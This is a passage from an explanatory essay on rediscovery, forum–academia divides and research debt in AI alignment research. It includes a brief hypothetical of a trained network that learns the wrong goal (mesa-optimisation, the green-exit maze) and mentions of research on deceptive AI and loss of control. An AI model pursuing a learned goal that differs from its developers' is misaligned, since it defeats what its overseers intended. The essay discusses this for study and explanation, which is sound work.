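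The paper doesn't mention the older field. Its authors may still have known about it, but they may have missed some ready-made tools. Other researchers have since described AI debate in the formal terms of argumentation theory, which suggests that those terms fit. When a critic complained about a similar omission, a reader compared the complaint to asking why a paper on human psychology didn't cite a paper on mice. The critic replied that authors needn't cite every relevant field, but should at least run a quick keyword search for closely related work.

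### Human preferences and social choice

Many developers train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and the developers fit a reward, r, to each response so that the rewards predict which one people will prefer:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Alignment researchers train models to produce responses with high rewards. Social choice theory, which is much older, is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Critics say that these researchers have paid it too little attention.

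For example, suppose three people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and two people rank them B, C, A. Each person compares every pair, which makes 15 comparisons. B wins seven, A wins six and C wins two. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the formula gives the highest reward to the response with the most wins, so B comes first. But three of the five people prefer A to B, so A would have won if C had not been an option.

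Social choice theorists would recognise this as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule whose weaknesses they know well. One weakness is that adding a response nobody ranks first can change which of the others wins. A developer who thinks of the reward as a measure of what "people" want may not notice this.

In the 2017 paper that made preference training well known, Paul Christiano and colleagues credited its formula to statistical work from 1952. They were trying to teach an AI system a task that is easy to judge but hard to specify, such as a backflip, and disagreement between judges was a side issue. It became central when companies began to train models for millions of users, and the field then needed the older literature more. The election suggests that some papers on learning values would gain from a comparison with formal theories of preference, though one defender of such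 research argued that few would, and that the research is closer to engineering than to science.

### Finite factored sets

In the standard theory of causality, developed mainly by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, researchers start with a list of variables, such as smoking and cancer, and ask which affect which. Sometimes nobody knows what the variables should be, as when the data are the pixels of a video. Researchers in causal representation learning try to learn suitable variables from such data.

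Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, published a theory of finite factored sets in 2021 that also does not use a fixed list. It starts with a set of possible worlds and considers different ways to describe them as combinations of independent choices. For example, if X and Y can each be 0 or 1, there are four possible worlds. One can specify a world by giving the values of X and Y, or by giving the value of X and whether Y matches it.

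Suppose the data show that X is independent of whether X and Y match, and that no other pair of these three facts is independent. Then the natural description uses X and the match as its basic choices. X depends on only one of these, while Y depends on both, so the theory implies that X comes before Y. Someone who looked only at X and Y would see that they were correlated but couldn't tell which came first.

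In the discussion of Casper's criticisms, one commenter seemed to say that academic work on causality had already covered what Garrabrant was working on. Another replied that Garrabrant knew Pearl's work and had explicitly extended it, and that the survey offered as evidence described the problem of choosing variables without solving it. The first commenter then explained that they meant only that the two approaches had the same motivating question, and that Garrabrant's was unlikely to add much unless the people working on it knew the hundreds of academics studying that question.

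That expectation is reasonable for research in general, but it can't settle whether a particular theorem is new. To show that finite factored sets were a rediscovery, a critic would have to find the same theory, or an equivalent one, in earlier work, and nobody in the exchange did. Garrabrant's defender still agreed that people in alignment are insular and often reinvent things.

### How many are rediscoveries

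None of the eight main cases is clearly a rediscovery. For superposition, sparse autoencoders, steering vectors, activation patching and causal scrubbing, the researchers either cited the earlier work or said they had known about it. Debate, preference training and finite factored sets address some of the same questions as older fields, but critics haven't shown that they repeat the same results. Among the weaker accusations, contrast-consistent search comes closest to a rediscovery, but it would be one only if the earlier probes used essentially the same method and Burns's team didn't know about them.

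Experienced people ran all eight projects, and critics noticed them because they were prominent, so zero out of eight is not an estimate of how often alignment researchers repeat finished work. Newcomers who reinvent inverse reinforcement learning seldom have anything to publish, so nobody accuses them of repeating earlier work.

The better-supported complaint is that new names and missing references make older work hard to find. For activation patching, researchers have largely fixed this. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) uses mediation analysis to organise the whole history of interpretability. *PatchLens* presents patching as an application of mediation analysis, and so does a recent textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which credits Vig's team. Casper and Nanda have also worked together, along with researchers from Anthropic and several universities, on *Open Problems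 in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

The same textbook, which appeared in October 2026, credits an older theory but seems not to apply it. It says that patching lets researchers make "definitive causal claims", although Vaidvanathan and colleagues had shown four months earlier that patching one component at a time can make an essential component look irrelevant.

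## Forum posts and academic papers: two literatures on alignment

People are more likely to overlook or rename earlier work when it appears somewhere they don't usually look. Alignment researchers publish partly on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum and partly in academic papers, and critics often blame this divide for repeated work. There is fairly good evidence that the two groups have been separate, but much less that their separation causes the repetition.

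### How the divide arose

Modern alignment research grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Until quite recently most academics regarded the subject as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal. Naomi Saphra compares their attitude to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Those who took alignment seriously mostly wrote for one another online.

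As AI models improved, researchers could test more ideas about alignment by experiment, and machine learning conferences and AI companies took up the subject. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), by the organisers of the ILIAD conference on theoretical alignment research, reports that this work grew enormously but favoured near-term problems suited to experiments. It adds that mathematical, conceptual and long-term work still lacked a suitable academic venue, so much of it stayed on the forums or in private conversations.

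### How each side works

The two kinds of publication differ in several ways that affect whether anyone notices repeated work.

| | Forum posts | Academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Time until others can read it | Almost none | Almost none for a preprint, at least three months for a conference |
| Who checks it | Anyone interested, in public comments | A few reviewers, usually in private |
| What earns credit | Votes and a reputation on the forum | Citations and acceptance by good venues |
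| Vocabulary | Terms from earlier posts about AI risk | Terms from machine learning or another discipline |
| How people find it | Links, site search and word of mouth | Databases such as Google Scholar, citations and social media |

Peer reviewers can insist that authors compare their work with earlier research. A forum reader may mention an older paper, but nobody has to look for one. One forum user argued that academics have to build on earlier work to get published, while forum writers get more votes, and have more fun, when they reinvent an idea in their own terms.

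That argument probably overstates the quality of academic review. A medical journal accepted Tai's version of the trapezoidal rule. In computer science, reviewing is unpaid and difficult, and Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly use ChatGPT to do it. ICML, a major machine learning conference, has condemned the practice.

Each side also finds the other hard to read. One forum user spent about two hours with the papers and websites of academics who work on AI safety, and could summarise the research fairly quickly but struggled to work out why the academics had done it. Academics who want to catch up on the forums face a huge number of posts, many of them written for readers who know the earlier ones. Forum users ask for summaries and academics ask for papers, and each group can blame the other's poor communication for its own ignorance.

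### Two communities studying language models

Interpretability is the best-documented example. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who had both worked in the older of the field's two communities, describe how the newer one formed.

The older community belonged to natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. By 2016 its members were publishing analyses of what neural networks had learned about grammar. They examined individual neurons and trained simple classifiers to detect linguistic information inside a network. Their first dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, took place in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular at NLP conferences. In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) added an interpretability track to its main conference.

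That same year Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability". Machine learning researchers were then mostly interested in images, and they usually explained an image classifier's decision by highlighting the pixels that mattered most to it. Olah wanted to distinguish this from studying a network's inner workings, which was new in computer vision. But in 2021 Olah's group turned to language models, where NLP researchers had been pursuing similar goals for about five years.

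Many of the people who followed came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Many had been persuaded that language models threatened humanity's survival and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs and forums, on the chat services Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops, and rarely posted it to arXiv or submitted it to academic venues. Outsiders probably had more trouble getting access to the chats and workshops than to the forums, where anyone could find public posts through a search engine.

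Each group may have misinterpreted the other's silence. Many NLP researchers didn't know that the new mechanistic interpretability community existed, but researchers in that community may have thought that NLP researchers stayed away from the forums because they weren't interested.

When the newcomers began publishing at conferences, the older community saw more of their work and complained on social media that much of it wasn't new. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year when people reinvent probing. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often start the history of language model research in 2021 or 2022, so people who learn from them miss the first five years.

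The two groups have since moved closer together, though they remained partly separate even after both were publishing academic papers. Many NLP researchers adopted the newer label "mechanistic interpretability", partly because students wanted to work on it and charities were funding it. The organisers of BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to a panel in 2023. Those researchers increasingly submitted papers to general machine learning conferences, but Neel Nanda conceded that they had not made the same effort with NLP venues. One deterrent was ACL's policy on preprints, which it has since changed.

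### What researchers have measured

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) compared the Alignment Forum with arXiv. They collected alignment writing from many sources, including 2,138 forum posts, 707 arXiv papers, 1,326 articles from blogs and personal websites, and 494 transcripts of talks and interviews. Most of their analysis covers only the forum posts and the arXiv papers.

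A language model converted the title and abstract of each of these texts into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects had similar lists. A clustering algorithm then sorted the texts into five groups. Kirchner and colleagues named the groups by looking at who had written the most in each, and checked the names against the most common words.

The groups on alignment foundations, human values and AI governance, which Kirchner and colleagues call theoretical, came mostly from the forum. Applied work, on AI agents and on tools such as language models, came mostly from arXiv. Forum posts usually had one author or a small team, while a few arXiv papers had more than 60 authors. Part of this difference arose because the forum didn't let all its users list co-authors until 2019.

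If one side mostly does theory and the other mostly does experiments, they are less likely to duplicate each other's work. They may still miss results they need, as when a theorist doesn't hear of an experiment that contradicts an assumption. The division also wasn't sharp. When Kirchner and colleagues mapped the texts by subject, the forum posts and the papers tended to occupy different regions but merged gradually.

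The study also shows that even a careful search can easily miss one side's work. At first, the number of arXiv papers seemed to fall steeply after 2019. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed recent papers because they had started from someone else's 2020 list. They trained a classifier on the papers they had and used it to search arXiv's AI section, which added 4,621 articles. With these included, the arXiv literature grew about as fast as the forum's.

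Given one alignment paper and one other paper that alignment researchers had cited, the classifier scored the alignment paper higher only about 75% of the time, so many of the 4,621 articles may not be about alignment. Even so, people who set out to catalogue the field had apparently missed much of its recent academic work. The classifier also recognised forum posts as alignment research, although it had learned only from papers, so the two sides can't have been using completely different terms.

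In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined a related divide by looking at who writes papers with whom. In their terms, safety researchers worry about loss of control and deceptive AI, while ethics researchers study present harms such as unfair decisions. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025.

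Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within the same community. Just 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller repeatedly shuffled the authors' labels and rewired their links at random, they very rarely found so much separation. But the communities overlap more than those figures suggest, because 51% of the same authors had matched keywords from both lists.

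Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and forum posts, so their figures aren't direct evidence about the forums. The figures do suggest that publishing at the same conferences isn't enough to make two groups work together. The researchers also didn't measure whether the groups read each other's work, and people can follow each other's research closely without writing a paper together. A direct test of the forum–academia divide would take posts and papers on the same questions and count how often each side cited the other, which neither study did.

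### Reasons for staying on the forum

Krueger (2023), in *Publish or perish*, condensed several conversations with AI safety researchers outside academia into a short dialogue. When Krueger urged them to publish at machine learning conferences, they gave three reasons for not doing so:

1. Everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.
2. They didn't know how to write machine learning papers.
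3. They were too busy, and nobody wanted to do it.

Krueger replied that strangers might have useful expertise and the researchers could learn to write papers or hire someone to help. Krueger answered the last reason by saying that funders should perhaps insist on work that other researchers could easily follow.

The first reason matters most for repeated work, because it treats a circle of colleagues as if it were the whole field.

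Krueger also suspected that not publishing protects researchers from competition, since anyone who wants to work on the same subject has to come to them. Commenters objected that anybody could follow a link and read the forum. One added that people who post an idea without publishing it make it easier for others to take the credit. This commenter thought the simplest explanation was that researchers believed academic papers took too much time.

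Another commenter, who works on alignment and neuroscience, said that writing for machine learning conferences could cut some people's research, and their communication with other alignment researchers, by half or more. This commenter instead used blog posts and emails to reach neuroscientists, some of whom replied that the commenter was perhaps the only person who had ever read their paper in detail, apart from close collaborators and referees.

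A third commenter thought researchers were weighing the wrong pros and cons. The author does the work of writing a paper, but other people get most of the benefit, so authors will publish less than would be best for the field. The commenter also warned that people can easily believe they are making progress when they are duplicating work they haven't heard of, which peer reviewers would quickly reject.

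Many forum users also object to the delay. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time at the frontier of AI. A former neuroscientist who had moved to LessWrong commented on *Publish or perish* that waiting for peer review greatly slows the exchange of ideas, and that reviewers discuss papers in private while commenters do so in public. Delay is a good reason not to wait for a conference, but preprints appear almost at once, so it is a weak reason not to post one. Preprints still take time to write, though, and Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time for writing.

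According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, a few people argued against publishing interpretability research for a different reason. They worried that it might help developers build more dangerous systems. Making papers easier to write would not change their minds, since they want fewer people to read the work. But their argument also applies to posting it on a public forum.

*Proceedings of ILIAD* reports that some academics consider alignment work sloppy, overconfident and ignorant of earlier research. Some alignment researchers consider academics slow, obsessed with credentials, and unwilling to face the hard problems or criticise misleading work in public. The paper says there is a lot of truth in the criticisms on both sides. The Alignment Forum's membership rules may also put academics off. Professional alignment researchers don't automatically qualify and have to earn the trust of existing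 members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong first.

### The dispute over a 2016 paper

The two sides can misunderstand each other even when they have read about the same idea, as they did in a quarrel on Twitter about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016. In their model, a person and a robot both act to satisfy the person's preferences, but only she knows what they are. The robot has to learn them from what she does, so it should act as if it might be wrong about them.

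About a decade later, Hadfield-Menell, by then a professor at MIT, complained about how people on LessWrong had received the paper. He had meant the model as a language for stating and comparing alignment problems precisely, but people there had attacked it as a failed solution to alignment. He thought that most trained researchers who tried to engage with LessWrong would have similar experiences. His first example was an economist who had posted theoretical work there and given up on alignment, but he wouldn't identify the person, so nobody could check the story.

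Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the site had more than 100 posts and 500 comments about the idea, and that he had spent over 50 hours on it himself. He thought readers were responding to Russell, who had publicly promoted the model as much more than a language. He also pointed out that Hadfield-Menell had never explained his own interpretation on LessWrong. Hadfield-Menell answered that he had explained it in person to many people from the site, and that they should judge the idea by the paper. Habryka thought it was reasonable to also consider what a co-author said elsewhere.

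Lawrence Chan, who had worked at the same Berkeley research centre as Hadfield-Menell and Russell, partly agreed with each of them. Hadfield-Menell had explained the idea to Chan several times from about 2017, but Chan had never written the explanation up for others. Chan guessed that the typical LessWrong commenter hadn't read the paper. But academic reviewers had made much the same mistake with a later paper, criticising it as if it proposed an algorithm. The researcher Rohin Shah had corrected the misunderstanding in a series of forum posts, but little discussion followed.

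Despite the divide, LessWrong users knew about this paper and argued about it for years, but many of them didn't understand its purpose. Several people could explain it, though they had mostly done so in conversation. Chan and Habryka each estimated that someone could have cleared up much of the confusion with roughly 20 to 30 hours of work.

Hadfield-Menell thinks the misunderstanding also harmed research, because people on LessWrong dismissed the model and so made little use of existing work on how to act well with incomplete information. Habryka disagrees and thinks the model took up too much of some very good researchers' time. Neither said that anyone had repeated the paper's results, so the case is evidence of a divide, and perhaps of missed opportunities, but not of duplicated work.

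### Answers that companies don't publish

Forum users and academics can read each other's work if they look for it, but neither group can read what AI companies don't publish. Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish in about 2022, as they turned research into products.

A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. Transformer also reported a former OpenAI researcher's claim that statements about the benefits of AI had to meet a much lower standard than statements about its dangers.

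In April 2025 the Financial Times reported similar changes at Google DeepMind, based on interviews with seven current and former scientists. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises the changes as stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. An excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds that the company holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing. It is unclear from the excerpt how many delayed papers concern alignment.

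If DeepMind delays releasing a finished paper by even six months, an outsider could start and finish a project in that time to answer a question the paper already answers. Outsiders may repeat the work at any time if the company never releases the paper.

Restrictions can also leave questions unanswered. The former OpenAI employee said that people avoid projects they don't expect to be able to publish. An outsider who wonders about such a question may be right that nobody has answered it, but she can't tell whether the company never looked for the answer or kept it secret.

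### Whether the divide causes repeated work

Suppose an academic spends months on a question that somebody has already answered on a forum. The divide is to blame only if all of the following are true:

1. The answer is on the forum but not in any paper.
2. The databases she searches don't cover the forum.
3. She doesn't search the forum itself, or she searches it with the wrong words.
4. Nobody she consults knows about the post.
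5. She would have found the answer if it had been in a paper.

Each of these is plausible. Much of the theoretical work was on the forum in 2022, and academic databases mostly list papers. Reviewers who knew both literatures could keep a repeated result from being published, but usually only after the researcher had done the work.

The fifth condition is easy to forget. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of the answers an academic might need are only on the forum and the rest are in papers, and that she would find 80% of the answers in papers but only 20% of those on the forum. She would overlook papers containing 14% of all the answers and posts containing 24%, so she would miss 38% in total. If every post were also a paper, she would still miss 20%, so ending the divide would prevent slightly less than half of her failures.

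Databases are a smaller obstacle for a forum user who repeats an academic result, because they already contain the paper. But the user has to think to search them and know the academic term for the idea.

Repetition would occur even in a single literature, partly because there is so much research. Someone who read ten papers a day would need 28 years to read the 102,329 conference papers that Roytburg and Miller started with, and almost two years to read the 6,442 on safety or ethics. LessWrong had more than 28,000 posts when Kirchner and colleagues collected them in 2022. People who read only their own side's work would still miss most of it.

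Machine learning researchers also neglect older and neighbouring work. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that more than three times as many ICML 2020 papers referred to the main computer vision conference as to any ACL conference. Machine learning researchers were already overlooking NLP before mechanistic interpretability became a separate community. Chan remarked in the Twitter exchange that people who write machine learning papers often haven't read past the abstract of work they cite. Medicine has no comparable divide between forums and journals, yet reports of clinical trials often leave out most earlier trials.

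The field's rapid growth is another cause, because new arrivals won't know much of either literature. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer.

These causes can also make the divide worse. A newcomer with time for only one reading list will probably choose one from the side where she has friends or a mentor, and the more there is to read, the less likely she is to try the other side's. It would therefore be hard to tell how much of the repeated work is due to each cause.

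The history of interpretability provides a rough test of whether the forums were the main reason that people reinvented NLP methods. If they were, reinvention should have declined once the newcomers moved to conferences, yet NLP researchers were still complaining about it in 2023 and 2024. This isn't conclusive, because nobody seems to have counted the complaints, and people can't complain about work they haven't seen. Some of the conference papers also came from projects that began before the move.

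The divide probably causes some repeated work, especially when the earlier result is theoretical and exists only in a forum post or a chat. But it is unlikely to be the main cause, because most of the older NLP papers were public and in academic databases, and other machine learning researchers overlooked them too.

### Attempts to join the two

The easiest remedy is to post forum research on arXiv, where academics are more likely to see it. One advocate wrote that this can take less than an hour if a post already looks like a paper. Others replied that few posts do, and that arXiv's moderators had rejected some hasty conversions. A commenter on *Publish or perish* who had helped turn two pieces of forum work into preprints said that both needed a lot of rewriting, but that it was clearly worthwhile. The commenter recommended starting with preprints, which bring many of the benefits of publication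 without the effort of peer review.

The organisers of ILIAD tried to combine the forum's speed with a journal's scrutiny. About 120 people attended their first conference, in 2024, and the organisers published nine papers afterwards. This took more than eight months, a delay they called silly in a field that may have little time. They had asked each author to review two randomly chosen submissions, so people often judged work outside their expertise.

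For the second issue, they planned to reduce delays by finishing reviews within two months, and to pay about $200 for each useful review. Reviewing would give someone a reason to compare the work with earlier research. Authors could submit work in the forum's own format, and Google Scholar would list the accepted papers, making them easier to find. A reviewer would also write a second abstract for each paper to help readers decide whether to read it.

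*The Alignment Journal*, which grew out of this project, goes further by requiring authors to put every submission on arXiv or a similar server, unless the server doesn't accept that type of paper. Its senior editors include Hadfield-Menell and Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI researcher who has published much of her work on the forums. Editors from both literatures might notice when a theorem from one already exists in the other.

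Even the journal's founders found it hard to address both audiences. When they announced it in *An Alignment Journal*, a reader said the post seemed to be for LessWrong users and cited phrases such as "credibly status-accruing". The founders replied that this was just how they talked and promised to use more conventional language.

The new venues will do little to narrow the divide in interpretability, where it is best documented. The ILIAD organisers generally turn interpretability papers away because good venues for them already exist, and the journal declines most of them too. The journal also doesn't yet plan to publish replications of experiments.

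There is very little evidence so far that any of this has reduced repetition. One commenter on Krueger's post had the impression that the field moved significantly towards clearer writing and academic publication in the two years after it appeared. ILIAD's nine papers are few compared with the more than 400 articles a year that Kirchner and colleagues had counted on the forum and arXiv by 2022. The Alignment Journal began by inviting selected authors and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, so it is too new to have had much effect.

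## Research debt: when many people are confused about a known result

People on LessWrong argued for years about the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but many of them misunderstood its purpose. Academic reviewers made much the same mistake with a later paper. Both groups could easily find the work, but they needed a better explanation of it.

*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) describes what a field loses when such explanations are missing. Programmers take on technical debt when they write code quickly in a way that will cause trouble later. Olah and Carter think researchers do something similar when they publish an idea in rough form and move on, because everyone who wants to use it afterwards has to struggle with it.

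The debt takes several forms. Sometimes nobody has written a good explanation of an important idea, which Olah and Carter call poor exposition. An idea may also be undigested, meaning that nobody has found the analogies and ways of thinking that would make it easy, or that those who have found them haven't published them. Researchers can also get stuck with bad abstractions and notation because they keep the first ones invented. For example, physicists still say an object with extra electrons has a negative charge. The last form is noise, which means that papers appear faster than anyone can sort through them. Olah and Carter think this is the main way experts experience research debt.

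To remedy this confusion, "Research Debt" proposes distillation, which means reworking known results to make them easier to understand. It argues that a good explanation often transforms the idea as well as polishing the prose, and that this can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery.

### The cost of explaining badly

Getting an idea from one person to another takes effort, which Olah and Carter call interpretive labor. The explainer can do most of it, or can do very little and leave the rest to the reader. When one person explains something to many, the total is roughly

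effort = a + bN

where a is the time the author spends explaining, b is the time each reader spends understanding, and N is the number of readers.

Suppose an author spends 20 hours writing up a result, and each of 200 readers then needs 5 hours to understand it. The total is 20 + 5 × 200, or 1,020 hours. If the author spends 40 more hours on the explanation and each reader then needs only 2 hours, the total falls to 60 + 2 × 200, or 460 hours. The author's extra 40 hours save the readers 600 hours altogether.

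Readers get all the benefit of the author's extra work, so an author who would rather start on the next result has little reason to do it. The extra work is also worthwhile only if there are at least 14 readers. Many papers never have that many careful readers, and most results are probably not worth distilling.

The formula leaves out readers who give up. Someone who abandons a badly explained paper after an hour spends less time on it than someone who persists for five, but learns nothing. Counting hours therefore understates the value of a good explanation.

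Olah and Carter also consider a group whose members all try to understand one another's work. Suppose each researcher has 400 hours a year to divide between explaining her own result and understanding her colleagues'. With the numbers above, she could understand 76 colleagues' results if everyone spent 20 hours explaining, and 170 if everyone spent 60. People in a larger group have to specialise, and they lose track of what the others know. Even 170 is less than a third of the field in technical AI safety, which had about 600 full-time researchers in 2025.

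### What shared confusion says about a field

A researcher who is curious about why a known result holds has a gap in her own understanding. If only she is puzzled, she can close the gap by reading or asking. But the same thing may puzzle many competent people, even though they have all read the published answer. The field then has the result but does not meet the last of the five conditions for knowing it, which is that the people who need the result understand it well enough to build on it.

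In that case her curiosity has led her to a real problem, which is that the field lacks an adequate explanation. The question itself is closed, so this is not a field gap. A second proof or another experiment would probably leave everyone as confused as before. Distillation would help, and she is well placed to do it because she knows which step puzzled her.

Sometimes nobody has an explanation to distil. Olah and Carter say that difficulty explaining an idea is often a sign of not fully understanding it, and a recent case in mathematics shows how this can happen to a whole field. The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that use polynomials to turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, such a function can be reversed near any point. The conjecture was that it could then be reversed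 everywhere.

On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which came out of work with the AI system Claude Fable. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it by computer the same day. That settled whether the conjecture was true, but the formula gave little idea of where it had come from. Terence Tao posted *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog the next day. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, later explained why the formula contains its particular combinations of variables, but they call the coefficients of those combinations "still an open problem". If they are right, nobody can yet answer a mathematician who is curious about those coefficients.

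### Telling a private confusion from a shared one

People who are confused often don't know how many others are. In *Research debt, double distilled*, Lucy Keer, who had finished a thesis in physics, agrees with Olah and Carter and hopes for more distillation in physics too. In a comment under the post, Keer admits to rarely writing down an intuition after grasping it, because by then it feels obvious or boring, or because of the worry that "maybe everyone else already secretly knows this and I'm the sole idiot". If enough people feel this way, each may think nobody else was confused.

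A rough way for someone to test whether others share her confusion is to ask several specialists, separately, to explain the result in their own words and apply it to the same example. For activation patching, she could ask whether a component of a network can still be essential if patching it alone changes nothing. It can, if it works only in combination with another component. If the specialists disagree, the confusion is shared and worth clearing up. If they all give the same answer and it makes sense to her, the confusion was probably hers alone, although she should still check whether anyone has written the answer down.

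Asking five specialists will probably reveal a common misunderstanding but may miss a rare one. If 30% of specialists have misread the result, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the five has. If 10% have, the chance is 41%. Specialists are also the most likely to have overcome the confusion, so it makes sense to ask some recent learners too. Even unanimous answers can be wrong if everyone learned the subject from the same popular guide.

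Confusion can also show up in writing, when readers keep asking the same question under a post or papers cite a result for something it doesn't show. The recent textbook that credits patching with "definitive causal claims" is an example. The number of readers matters, since twenty confused comments are much weaker evidence if 100,000 people read the post than if 200 did.

### Mesa-optimisation, explained again and again

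Developers train a neural network by adjusting it until it scores well on an objective they have chosen. The network may itself work by searching for actions that achieve an objective of its own. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimiser. They used the term "inner alignment" for the problem of making its objective match the developers' objective.

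Suppose developers train a network to reach the exit in mazes where the exit door is always green. It might learn to look for exits or for green things, and it would score equally well in training either way. The difference would appear only in a maze with a red exit and a green chair.

One researcher on the Alignment Forum considers the 2019 work itself a distillation, and among the most valuable in the field, because many people were already using its ideas. But a newcomer found every sentence heavy and wrote a distillation of the first part. Months later, they found the original much easier. Rob Miles, who makes videos about alignment research, has also explained the idea. In 2020 Hubinger published a clarification because people were confused about the definition of inner alignment.

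The newcomer may mostly have lacked background, which reading supplied, but specialists had trouble with the definition too. Suppose a network has learned to turn towards green things by reflex, without searching for anything. Specialists who reserve "inner alignment" for networks that search will say that it doesn't have an inner alignment problem, while those who use the term for any network that learns the wrong goal will say that it does. They may agree completely about how the network behaves, so a short explanation of the two meanings would clear up their disagreement, whereas a new theorem would not.

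Whether present training methods produce mesa-optimisers with the wrong goals is a separate, open empirical question, which researchers can't answer by explaining the 2019 work. A researcher curious about mesa-optimisation could be puzzled by the term, the argument or this open question. She needs to know which before deciding whether to read, write or run an experiment.

### The rise and end of Distill

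Olah and Carter's essay appeared in Distill, an online machine learning journal that Olah helped launch for this kind of work. One of its best-known articles, from 2016, explained t-SNE, a method for drawing complicated data as points on a flat map. *Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025) points out that a typical paper shows a t-SNE picture without explaining why its settings were chosen. The Distill article let readers change the settings and see what happened to the picture.

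In July 2021 Distill (2021) announced a one-year break, and it has not resumed regular publication. Its founders had expected researchers to write more explanations if a journal gave them academic credit. After four years the editors no longer believed this. Institutions that were open to unusual work accepted good articles wherever they appeared, and publication in a journal didn't persuade the others. The editors thought the main obstacles were the effort each article took and the rare combination of scientific and design skills it required.

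Distill's volunteer editors spent more than 50 hours improving some of the early articles. If an article saved each reader three hours, 17 readers would justify that time. The articles had far more readers than that, so the effort was probably worthwhile overall, even though the editors burned out.

The journal format caused other problems. Editors mentored authors and then had to decide whether to reject their work. The editors were also among the few people who enjoyed writing such articles, but critics thought it looked corrupt for them to publish their own, so the editors held several back.

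Oderinwale, writing for the Topos Institute, suggests making distillation easier with reusable diagrams and templates, and sharing the work among many contributors, as Wikipedia does. Reusable parts would save design time but wouldn't help anyone find a better way to think about a difficult idea. Volunteers may also be scarce. Oderinwale notes that most papers on alphaXiv, a site where readers can comment on preprints, have no comments.

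Oderinwale also wants funders and universities to give credit for distillation, but here the objection that explaining earns researchers little is still strong. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis jokes that expository work "counts negative" in mathematics, and quotes G. H. Hardy on the scorn of "the men who make for the men who explain". Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, urges mathematicians to put less weight on being first to solve a problem and more on explaining and refereeing. Distill's experience suggests that a new venue won't achieve this unless the people who hire and promote researchers change what they reward.

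### Calls and prizes on the alignment forums

In the 2022 post *Call For Distillers*, johnswentworth wrote that many technical alignment researchers are "bad-to-mediocre" at explaining their results. As a personal example, johnswentworth described a result about abstraction that took about two months to write up after the rough mathematics was finished. The write-up still didn't explain well why the result was interesting.

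The post proposed two kinds of distiller. An independent distiller explains published work, as Miles does. An adjunct distiller works directly with a researcher and regularly writes up that person's thinking. Mark Xu, for instance, had written up some of Hubinger's and Paul Christiano's ideas. An adjunct distiller can publish ideas that would otherwise stay in the researcher's head.

The post inspired a student competition, which its organisers announced in *Calling for Student Submissions*. They received 48 entries from 26 universities and gave out 17 prizes. The winner, Adam Khoja, explained a research programme that johnswentworth had proposed. The organisers and judges spent about 130 to 150 hours on the competition. The main organiser mostly judged its success by whether it found promising people, and a couple of newcomers later joined reading groups or attended social events run by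 the organiser's student group. It is unknown how much time the entries saved other readers.

The wave of distillations that followed disappointed some people who had encouraged it. One forum member thought a few were great but had begun to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title, because so many came from people still learning the subject. Another researcher said that most of the distillations on the forum, including some of their own, had taught the writer something but were useless to almost everyone else. johnswentworth later agreed with a critic that the call had not addressed the main bottleneck, which is that hardly anyone knows how to reliably explain things well.

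All of this supports the objection that distillation needs expertise, and Olah and Carter warned from the start against giving the work to less skilled people. But someone who first understood an idea last month may remember what was hard about it, which an expert may have forgotten. Keer makes a similar observation about Kalid Azad, who began the mathematics site BetterExplained as a student. A learner can write the first draft and a specialist can check it, which takes the specialist much less time than writing one.

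Others on the forum disliked the word itself and asked why people in alignment couldn't just say "writing", "teaching" or "explaining". Renaming a familiar activity does make it harder to find what educators already know about it.

### Asking an AI model to explain

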